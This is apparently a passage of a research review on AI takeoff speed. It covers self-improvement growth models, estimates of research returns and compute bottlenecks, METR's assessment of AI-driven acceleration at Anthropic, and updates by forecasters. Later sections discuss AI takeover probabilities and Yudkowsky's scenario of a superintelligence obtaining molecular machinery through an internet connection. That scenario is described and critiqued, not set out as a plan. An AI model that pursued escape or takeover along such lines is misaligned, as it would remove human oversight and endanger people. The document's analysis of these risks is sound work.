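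Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching a vertical asymptote. Suppose *A* is the number of AI researchers, and each researcher's productivity rises slowly with that number, in proportion to log(*A*). Then dA/dt = k × A × log(A), and the number of digits in *A* grows exponentially. Each doubling takes less time than the last, yet *A* is finite on every date. In continuous equations, such cases occupy a narrow band just above exponential growth, but Ord shows that they are the normal case when improvements arrive in generations. A laboratory that sees monthly growth of 10 per cent, then 20, then 30 is therefore not necessarily heading for a singularity, and no one can tell from measurements over a limited period whether it is.

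Ord points out that AI research contains many loops of different lengths. Replacing today's chip-making technology takes decades, improving the main training process takes months, and rewriting the software that connects a model to its tools can take seconds. But the quickest loops change only a small part of the system and soon run out of improvements, so he expects a limit to how short generations can become.

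He thinks an explosion would then plausibly go through phases. Growth would start out exponential at the pace of human research, then accelerate as AI took over the research and the time between AI generations fell. Once that time could fall no further, growth would be exponential again, but much faster. It would finally level off, perhaps far below the limits of intelligence, because the kind of chip, the kind of algorithm or the available training data held it back.

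*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. The number measures how much research productivity an improvement adds, relative to how much harder the next improvement is. When it is above 1, gains amplify from one development cycle to the next. If it is 2, for example, a small gain can at most double in each cycle. Hiring people and buying chips speeds up progress, but gains can't amplify arbitrarily fast unless the cycle also gets shorter.

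Burtsev also shows that laboratories that learn from one another can pass the threshold together even if none would pass it alone. An intelligence explosion could then happen across a whole industry, so one project would not necessarily leave the others behind.

Another gap between these equations and a takeoff is that the derivation from Jones defines *A* as efficiency, so the number of AI researchers that the chips can run is what explodes. Ord calls this a labour explosion and distinguishes it from an explosion of intelligence, which the equations don't yet model. He regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming cleverer. But he adds that even unlimited computing power might not make today's kind of AI good at work with no clear way to score the answers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrates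 the difference between efficiency and intelligence with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In the standard model, some number of first-year computing students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

### Estimates of the returns

Chan and colleagues take their main evidence from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which estimates the returns to research effort, *r*. If doubling software research doubles the software's efficiency, *r* is 1, and if efficiency quadruples, *r* is 2. When *r* is above 1, fully automated research speeds itself up. Ho and Whitfill measured research by the number of published papers and obtained central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models.

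Chan and colleagues use these figures to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. The averages across the three fields are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for software progress. Nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress is then ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth at today's pace takes about five weeks. This assumes that *r* stays constant and nothing else slows progress.

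In Jones's model *r* equals λ ÷ β, whereas the exponent *p* equals 1 + λ − β. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so they share a threshold, but they are different numbers. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, *r* is 2 and *p* is only 1.3. In Chan and colleagues' calculation both are about 1.39, but only because β happens to be almost exactly 1. (Ord adds to the confusion by using the letter *r* for the exponent.)

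If we keep *r* at 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months with λ at 1 and 44 months with λ at 0.5. A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, while in Jones's model λ is normally at most 1. The 17-month estimate is therefore optimistic about speed for an *r* of 1.39. It is cautious in another way, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any immediate jump when millions of automated researchers join in.

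### Do ideas get harder too quickly?

If ideas become harder to find faster than the workforce grows, the loop fades. The evidence that they don't is thin. For two of Ho and Whitfill's three fields, the 90 per cent range extends well below 1, the level under which the loop fades. Only the range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, stays above it. A comparison by Tadepalli includes an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess.

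Counting papers also misses a lot of relevant research. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a feature of modern language models that drew heavily on work in computer vision. If research in neighbouring fields grew more slowly than the research they counted, the true returns are higher than estimated. But Chan and colleagues note that the estimates come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, and some software improvements only help in larger models, so the returns would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. Jones also designed his model for economies in which research grows by a few per cent a year, and nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows a hundredfold.

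Tadepalli's newer estimate separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing on the tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do. If only efficiency improves, research is held up by the tasks that still need people, while improving capability alone spreads the same number of AI workers over more and more jobs. A self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires the returns on both to exceed 1.

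Tadepalli's central estimate for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold, but the one for efficiency is only 1.07, with a 95 per cent range of 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations that varied the inputs, though Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The result depends mainly on how fast AI is becoming cheaper to run, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest progress produced one.

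In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the self-improvement loop is already strong enough for progress to accelerate without extra people or chips. They multiply three quantities, and the loop is strong enough if the product exceeds 1.

- The return to research comes out at about 1, since software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
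- The response of AI capability to software efficiency is about 6.5, on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.
- The response of research to AI capability is the unknown.

For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent (1 ÷ 6.5). Cunningham and colleagues calculate a gain of about 9 per cent a point, based on staff reports of a roughly fourfold gain at Anthropic while its models improved by 16 points. They think even this is probably too high. On these figures the loop is not yet self-sustaining, although they believe it is getting stronger.

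The conclusion assumes a return to research of 1, but the data are uncertain, and another plausible value reverses it. At 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, the threshold falls from 15 per cent to about 8 per cent, which the loop has already passed.

### Experiments need chips

Researchers have to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips could spend most of their time waiting for results. How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out by estimating the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing. They used data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing between 2014 and 2024, as chips became cheaper relative to wages. Labour can stand in for computing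 if the elasticity is above 1, but a shortage of computing eventually stops progress if it is below 1.

The same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, depending on how computing power is measured. Using raw computing power, the estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power was 2.58, so a software explosion is possible. The estimate fell to about zero when the measure was the number of experiments a firm could run at close to the size of its largest models, which means extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. Such experiments become more expensive as models grow, even while chips get cheaper.

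The data aren't good enough to show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every firm always spent a third as much computing on research as on training. If the true ratio was different but constant, the error would matter little, but if the ratio changed much over the decade, the second estimate could be badly wrong. Which version is closer to the truth depends on whether researchers can tell from small experiments what will work in a large model. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and better AI researchers might learn to do this more often.

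Ho and Whitfill also consider a middle case, in which extra labour always helps but computing accounts for two thirds of the research effort. This divides their estimates of *r* by three and puts all of them below 1. If this is right, the loop should fade unless the supply of chips keeps growing. The supply may well keep growing, since better AI earns money that buys more chips, but Cunningham and colleagues expect this second loop to be slower.

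A shortage of chips can prevent runaway software progress and still allow a large speedup. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson works through a standard economic formula in which computing limits progress. Under that formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times, which would fit a year of progress at today's pace into about 12 days.

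### Data, and tasks that resist automation

According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text for training models is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Progress in mathematics and programming depends less on such text, because models can learn from their own attempts, which can be checked automatically. AI research also suits this method, because an AI can change a program, run it and see whether it improved. The method suits biology less well, because feedback comes from slow, expensive experiments.

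Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the feedback loop in AI research to accelerate. A laboratory's software efficiency could therefore explode while its AI got better at biology or politics at about the old pace. That would be a fast takeoff in AI research without a crossing to superintelligence, at least until some discovery carried over to the other fields.

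Tasks that AI can't do slow progress even within AI research. As with dynomight's work in mathematics, once AI has removed nearly all the work from one part of the job, improving that part further saves almost nothing. Some parts can also be improved only so far. A program that already gets 50 per cent of a chip's maximum performance can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, which end when the easy parts are done and begin again if AI learns to do the harder ones.

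Tadepalli's high estimate for capability suggests that AI might overcome these obstacles quickly. The estimate is based on how long a task can be, measured by the time a human needs to do it, for AI to have a 50 per cent chance of completing it. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days, and in Tadepalli's model each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the remaining research work. After four doublings, less than 3 per cent would be left. But the model assumes that only a task's length makes it hard to automate. Choosing a research direction may be hard for other reasons, and Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will resist automation longest.

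Experiments may not soon settle whether AI can keep the research loop going by itself. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that tests in the next year or two would use AI that can't yet complete the whole loop, so the returns would diminish even if a later AI could sustain it.

### Training takes time

Long training runs are the most obvious limit on how quickly one generation of models can follow another. Training a leading model can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation, software becomes 16 times better over the last four doublings, which together take only about three months. That is roughly the time of one such run, so most of the gains would have to come from improving existing models or making them cheaper to run.

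Two methods may shorten the crossing to some extent. Developers can keep improving a model after its main training, and they can shorten training runs by making them more efficient. A tenfold gain in training efficiency would let a laboratory repeat a three-month run in nine days, but the new model would be no better than the old one. To put the whole gain into a better model, the laboratory would have to train for three months again. It could also split the gain, training for less than three months and getting a smaller improvement. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on the limits of either method.

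### Months without a runaway

Most of this research is about whether the loop can sustain itself, but a takeoff of months doesn't require that. Ord stresses that even a tenfold speed-up that left the shape of the curve unchanged would bring a decade of progress every year and many of the same dangers.

A feedback loop that is slowing down can also produce a large improvement before it fades. Suppose automation suddenly makes research ten times faster, and *p* is only 0.8, so that each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the one before. If software used to double every 4.5 months, the first doubling now takes two weeks. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take nine months instead of almost four years at the old steady pace, though long training runs could make this take longer.

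The length of the crossing depends on the size of the gap as well as the speed-up. If superintelligence is ten years of research away at today's pace, a steady tenfold speed-up gets there in a year and a thirtyfold one in four months. If it is 50 years away, the tenfold speed-up takes five years and the thirtyfold one takes 20 months. A modest speed-up is therefore enough for a crossing of months if superintelligence requires only a few more years of ordinary research, but if it requires several decades, the loop has to overcome nearly all the frictions.

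## Has a fast takeoff begun?

AI has already sped up AI research, at least at one leading company. The best evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. Anthropic let METR examine internal data for about 11 weeks from mid-August 2026, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI caused most of the increase.

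The growth models depend on the returns to research, which nobody has measured well. METR's figure is useful because it is based on the observed pace of AI progress.

### What METR measured

The blogger thezvi quotes METR's central finding, which uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about two years of progress in one, at the earlier pace. METR's researchers are less certain than the interval suggests, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

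The estimate relies heavily on models that Anthropic has not released and outsiders cannot test. Three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. These models rule out the possibility that abilities jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise rose at the old rate. According to thezvi, one could still argue for that from the public models alone.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, which rules out one other explanation, but it thought other causes played a large part in late 2025. One may have been a change in training methods, since a better method can speed up progress without any feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*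 (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

Money may also explain some of the acceleration. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. They and METR could both be right, because money also pays for staff, data and chips for experiments.

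Anthropic's employees report productivity gains much larger than twofold. Those using its best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These figures come from interviews and informal polls on Slack. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and thought it gave little evidence about the overall risk.

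Still, a twelvefold gain for staff is compatible with a doubled pace. Suppose labour makes up a third of the research effort and computing the rest, the middle case Ho and Whitfill considered. Twelve times as much labour then speeds up research by a factor of about 2.3, the cube root of 12. If staff overstate their gain by a factor of two, research still speeds up by a factor of about 1.8. We therefore can't use the doubling to check whether the employees are right.

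The increase in code output suggests the same thing. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. In a note METR published in July (2026), Thomas Kwa worked out what this implies for productivity. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic formula makes them 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. If AI mainly speeds up the less important code, they are 2.3 to 2.7 times as productive. But AI may write more than twice as many lines for the same job, and people may now ask for code that is barely worth having. If only half the new code counts, the first formula makes researchers twice as productive.

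### What the public can't check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said Anthropic withheld the details because they are commercially sensitive and because they could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is good, but the redactions leave everyone else relying on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models.

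METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This is striking because much of the theoretical dispute is about chips for experiments. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in, and its analysis of them is the most important material that Anthropic removed from the public version.

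METR's conclusion also covers only tasks with a clear measure of success. People are still part of Anthropic's loop, and most of the speed-up comes from AI helping them. McCandlish says AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

### How forecasters reacted

The AI Futures Project is the group behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. That was the group's single most likely year at the time, and its median forecasts were somewhat later. In December 2025 it replaced its forecasting model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. Kokotajlo's own forecast was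 now "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. (The group complained a month later, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), that press reports of the change contained substantial errors.)

Much of the delay came from the new model's assumption that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. At first the evidence seemed to support this caution. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75 per cent. But in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. An update in August changed little.

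METR's report then directly contradicted the assumption. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of AI speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November, five months ahead of the original scenario. Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

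They used several methods, with these results:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Old model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste (judging which ideas are worth trying) | July to September 2027 |
| Extending the growing effect of each index point on research speed | July to December 2027 |
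| Extending Anthropic's record of how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement among the dates is weaker evidence than it seems. Nearly all the methods depend on figures from inside Anthropic, so an error in those figures could move most of the dates together. The earliest date comes from a model that had just failed. Lifland and colleagues kept only the few runs that happened to match the new data, and runs that accelerate early tend to keep accelerating. When they also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later. They investigated why the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

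Other people changed their forecasts less, or started from different ones. thezvi gives a little under a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and thinks many people were only catching up with what the laboratories had been saying for months. Ege Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

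### Did Christiano change his mind?

Paul Christiano, long the leading advocate of gradual takeoff, now thinks superintelligence has about a one in three chance of arriving within a year if development does not slow, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). He thought the risk of AI taking over in that year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and well above 10 per cent if developers went ahead at full speed. In his Hinton Lectures earlier in November, he put the chance of an eventual takeover at about 50 per cent if developers build AI in the quickest and easiest way. He also said that such numbers are personal opinion and do not come from a quantitative model.

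He shifted his view because of AI's recent results in mathematics and computer science research and the recent reports from METR and Anthropic. He stresses that the pace has roughly doubled even with diminishing returns and scarce computing power. He says the most obvious error in his past forecasts was that things moved much faster than he anticipated (thezvi quotes the passage).

Christiano's old position combined a forecast about the economy with the view that AI improves in small steps. His present account keeps that view of AI. In it, AI does a growing share of the research, so progress speeds up from twice the old pace to several times that, without a single leap. thezvi remarks that Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

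The economic forecast is more likely to be wrong. If superintelligence arrives in late 2027 and world output doubles during 2028, with no four-year doubling before that, takeoff will have been fast by his 2018 test. It could still count as slow if building factories and robots takes so long that world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one.

So his new probabilities follow from his old view of how AI improves, combined with much faster progress than he expected. The main expectation he has dropped is the reassuring one, that years of obvious economic change would warn everybody before the most powerful systems arrived. He still sees a two-in-three chance that superintelligence takes longer than a year.

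### The evidence from real work

Naam objects that forecasters measure AI on the wrong tasks. METR's best-known benchmark tracks how long a task AI can complete, the kind of measure that Tadepalli used. The length of task that AI can complete with 80 per cent success rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. For newer models, people often extrapolate task length from the capabilities index, where a rise of about five points has corresponded to each doubling in task length.

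OpenAI and Google have now published data on how well AI does the tasks their own staff give it. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because he allows for unclear or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Extrapolating the benchmark trend implies about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the real figures.

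If the gap stayed at thirty-three times, it would cause a delay of less than two years, because it equals about five doublings and Tadepalli's rate is one doubling every 131 days. This is only a rough estimate, since Tadepalli's rate is for 50 per cent success. Naam accepts that exponential growth soon closes even a hundredfold gap, so his case depends on his other finding, that the gap is widening. From June to October, the tasks that AI could do at OpenAI lengthened much more slowly than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continues, the forecasts for 2027 are far too early, but the evidence covers only a few months at one company.

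Some of the gap arises because METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and someone who knows the field well may be up to ten times faster. METR and the *AI 2027* team had both warned that benchmark times might not match real ones. If the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap is only three- or fourfold, or seven to nine months of progress at the same rate. Naam replies that the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps are much larger than tenfold.

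Another answer is that short tasks can be enough to double the pace. A researcher who hands over dozens of 15-minute jobs a day, and redoes the one in five that fail, can save a lot of time. This fits METR's finding that most of the speed-up comes from assistance. Naam's data is a much bigger problem for forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher, which has to carry out long projects without anyone to catch its mistakes. Patel partly agrees with the sceptics, arguing in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030.

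Naam's argument also casts doubt on METR's headline number of 1.9, which comes from benchmarks. METR's *Notes* independently supports his suspicion, reporting that people who maintain software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark. But benchmarks that exaggerate ability by the same factor every year would not distort a comparison between one year's growth and another's. The exaggeration creates a false acceleration only if it grows faster than it used to. That may have happened at OpenAI since June. The evidence that could settle whether it happened at Anthropic is in the redacted pages, and Naam calls the company's secrecy irresponsible.

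Cunningham and colleagues calculated that, for the loop to sustain itself, each point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Anthropic's staff reported that their gain doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the best internal model. Even if the staff are right, that meets the threshold only if the newer model is no more than about five points better.

METR's latest tests have not made the dispute easier to resolve. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

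### What researchers expected in 2025

Most of these forecasters think about takeoff for a living. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with people who build or study AI systems. Of the 182 researchers invited, 25 agreed and were interviewed in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits.

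Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 doubted explosive growth for technical reasons. Eleven mentioned computing power as a limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI.

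Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through step-by-step improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new concepts to overcome. Company staff said they had watched earlier objections turn out false, but admitted that people who believe in this path tend to leave universities for the companies. Some sceptics pointed out that companies gain from exaggerating. One doctoral student said raising the subject at a university could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

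The sample can't show what AI researchers in general believe, because most of those invited did not take part and some participants came through personal recommendations. The first author alone also devised the categories for sorting the answers. One headline result looks weaker in the full paper. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies to keep their most capable research systems increasingly to themselves, but the results section counts only half of the 20 who gave a clear answer. At Anthropic, at least, the prediction has held for the models behind the acceleration.

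The interviews are now most useful for the milestones that people named before the events of 2026. Whether AI has reached them depends on which measure one trusts. One researcher said to watch for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive, and Anthropic's staff now report being twelve times as productive. Several others named AI that could do 40 hours of work alone. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates from Anthropic's index that the best models can do 30 to 40 hours, but Naam's figures suggest they can reliably do only about 15 minutes.

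### From a doubled pace to a takeoff of months

A one-time doubling in the pace of AI research would not produce a fast takeoff. If superintelligence is ten years away at the old pace, it is still five years away at twice that pace. A takeoff of months needs the pace to keep rising. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

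How quickly it would compound is very uncertain. Lifland and colleagues use a speed-up from AI of about 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, and at least two simple curves fit those figures. In one, the whole pace grows by a factor of about 1.4 every six months. In the other, only AI's contribution (the part of the pace above 1) grows by a constant factor, which is 3.5 every six months because it rose from 0.2 to 0.7. The table shows how long different amounts of progress would take from November 2026 on each curve, if nothing else interferes.

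| Progress needed, at the old pace | Speed-up stays at 1.7 | Whole pace × 1.4 every six months | AI's contribution × 3.5 every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5.9 years | 2.3 years | 1.4 years |
| Last 5 of those 10 years | 2.9 years | 9 months | 4 months |
| 50 years | 29 years | 4.4 years | 2.1 years |

The middle row is the most relevant to takeoff speed. Suppose AI reaches roughly human level halfway through the ten years of progress. The crossing then takes nearly three years at the current pace, nine months on the slower curve and four months on the faster one. METR's finding therefore makes a takeoff of months much more plausible than it was a year ago. It gives almost no support to a takeoff of weeks, which would also require laboratories to produce and test new systems far faster than they do now.

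The speed-up would be about 2.4 by May 2027 on the slower curve and about 3.5 on the faster one. Even another investigation like the one at Anthropic might not distinguish the two if its margin of error were as wide as METR's, which ran from 1.3 to 3 around a central figure of 2.

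## Could a superintelligence gain precise control of matter, and how soon?

Faster AI research produces better software, but software needs machines to move anything. To control matter precisely, a superintelligence would need machines that nobody has built yet, and someone would have to build and test the first ones. That could take a week or ten years, however quickly the AI became superhuman.

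### What Drexler proposed

Eric Drexler worked out the physics of molecular manufacturing in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on his doctoral thesis. He summarised it in *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003), an exchange of letters with the chemist Richard Smalley in Chemical & Engineering News.

The book describes a factory that would fit on a desk. As in an ordinary factory, computers would control the work, conveyors would carry the parts, and machines of different sizes would assemble small parts into larger ones. The smallest machines would bring reactive molecules together in exactly the right position to bond where the designer wants, a process Drexler calls mechanosynthesis. The products would be large enough to see and use, with every atom in its intended place, and they could include more factories. The factory would contain no living cells or swarms of tiny robots, although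 many people imagine both.

In most chemistry, molecules drift randomly in a liquid and react when they collide in the right orientation. Holding them in position would prevent most unwanted collisions. Drexler calculated that, with well-chosen molecules, a device could carry out about a million reactions a second, as reliably as a computer switches between 0 and 1.

He expected such factories to be enormously productive. A part a million times smaller can move back and forth a million times as often, so each kilogram of machinery would make a million times as much. If a normal factory takes a year to produce its own weight in goods, the miniature one would take about half a minute. It would still need raw materials and a way to get rid of heat, and either could slow it down a great deal.

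### The dispute with Smalley

Smalley had won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, a family of hollow carbon molecules. He strongly supported nanotechnology research but thought Drexler's machines were physically impossible. In 2001 he argued that a machine placing atoms one at a time would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms nearby. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they held would stick to them.

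Drexler replied that his machines have no such fingers and instead move whole molecules, whose atoms are already bonded to one another. Smalley responded that enzymes, the proteins that drive reactions in living cells, do precise work without fingers but need water, and that water-based chemistry can't make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. Without water, he said, Drexler would need a kind of chemistry that scientists had failed to find for centuries.

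Drexler pointed out that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes. If a reaction gives the wrong product, the designer can change the conditions or make something else. Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together with a robot arm would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He thought the list of reactions that work reliably was probably very short.

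Drexler was right about the "fat fingers" objection, because Smalley was attacking a machine Drexler had never proposed. Their disagreement about chemical reactions is harder to settle, because it depends on how many reactions work reliably. Drexler relied on calculations, and Smalley on a chemist's experience of how often reactions go wrong. Living cells constantly build molecular machines, so self-copying molecular machinery is possible with soft materials in water. But cells don't show that anyone can do the same with diamond in a vacuum.

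The year after the exchange, the magazine The New Atlantis wrote that nobody had been able to sustain a scientific case against Drexler's version of nanotechnology. Even if that is true, his designs could still fail when someone tries to build them.

Even if Drexler was right about everything, the route he described to precise control of matter is slow. Engineers would first make simple molecular machines that assemble themselves in liquid. They would use these machines to gain some control over where reactions happen, then use that control to build better machines. He thought this would take a coordinated engineering programme in which each stage has to work before the next can start.

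### A lower bound and its weakness

Yudkowsky has sketched how a superintelligence with little more than an internet connection might get its own molecular machinery. He calls the sketch a "lower-bound model" because it describes the least a superintelligence could do, and he doesn't predict that events will follow it. A human who had read *Nanosystems* could think of this route. A far cleverer mind would have the same option and probably better ones that Yudkowsky isn't clever enough to think of. It's possible to predict the outcome without knowing the method, just as a village football team can expect to lose to Brazil without knowing who will score.

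This is a good reason not to judge the whole argument by one scenario. But a scenario offered as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do has to be one that would work. If molecular manufacturing is impossible, or takes ten years of experiments, a superintelligence can't rely on it. The argument then rests on the general expectation that a clever enough mind will find some way, which is harder to test. We know how good Brazil's football team is from hundreds of earlier matches, but we have no such record for a superintelligence.

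### Why the first design might not work

The forum post *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* makes the main objection to a rapid route, which is that a new kind of machine depends on facts about the physical world that nobody has measured, however clever its designer is. Measuring them takes good laboratories, many prototypes and detailed reports on how each one failed.

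Some complicated things work the first time they are built. An experienced engineer can design a new circuit board, have a factory make it, and expect it to run, because the engineer chooses from a catalogue of chips whose behaviour is extremely predictable. There is no such catalogue for molecular machines.

The AI could try to simulate everything instead. Physicists know the relevant laws very well, but calculating their exact consequences for a large object takes far too much computing power. A commenter on the post replies that approximate methods already give quite accurate results for molecules with a tiny fraction of the computing power, and keep improving. Designers also don't need to simulate every atom of a finished machine. Chip designers study a single transistor in great detail, then treat it as a simple component when they combine millions of them. This reply is strong once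 a few reliable components exist, but weaker while the designer is still looking for the first.

Yudkowsky replied in that discussion with the example of protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. In 2008, people told him that even a superintelligence was very unlikely to solve it. AlphaFold 2, an AI system much less capable than a human in most ways, later largely solved it. He thinks the argument about experiments comes from the same way of thinking and would have led to the same mistake.

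AlphaFold should make anyone cautious about declaring a problem too hard for AI. But it learned from a large database of protein shapes that scientists had already measured experimentally, and no such database can exist for machines that nobody has built. Another reader notes that AlphaFold still makes many errors on some kinds of protein, and that predicting how proteins interact is even harder.

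A passage from Drexler's later book *Radical Abundance*, quoted by a reader, supports both sides. People can often design around what they don't know. Engineers built bridges long before anyone could calculate the stresses in them, by making the bridges stronger than they should need to be. But Drexler adds that engineers learn the strength of a particular grade of steel by looking it up in a table or pulling a sample until it breaks, not by calculating it.

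According to the post, a superintelligence would learn little of what it needs by hiding its experiments inside other people's research, because the missing facts are mostly specific to molecular machines and experiments on something else wouldn't reveal them.

### Counting the rounds

Both sides agree that a better designer would need fewer experiments, but they disagree about how many fewer. Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the number.

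Suppose a team of human engineers needs 60 rounds of work to get a new kind of machine running. Each round takes 30 days of thinking and 5 days of testing, so the project takes 2,100 days, or nearly six years. An AI that thinks instantly but learns no more from each test than people do still needs 60 tests, which take 300 days. If it also learns enough from each test to need only 12, it finishes in 60 days.

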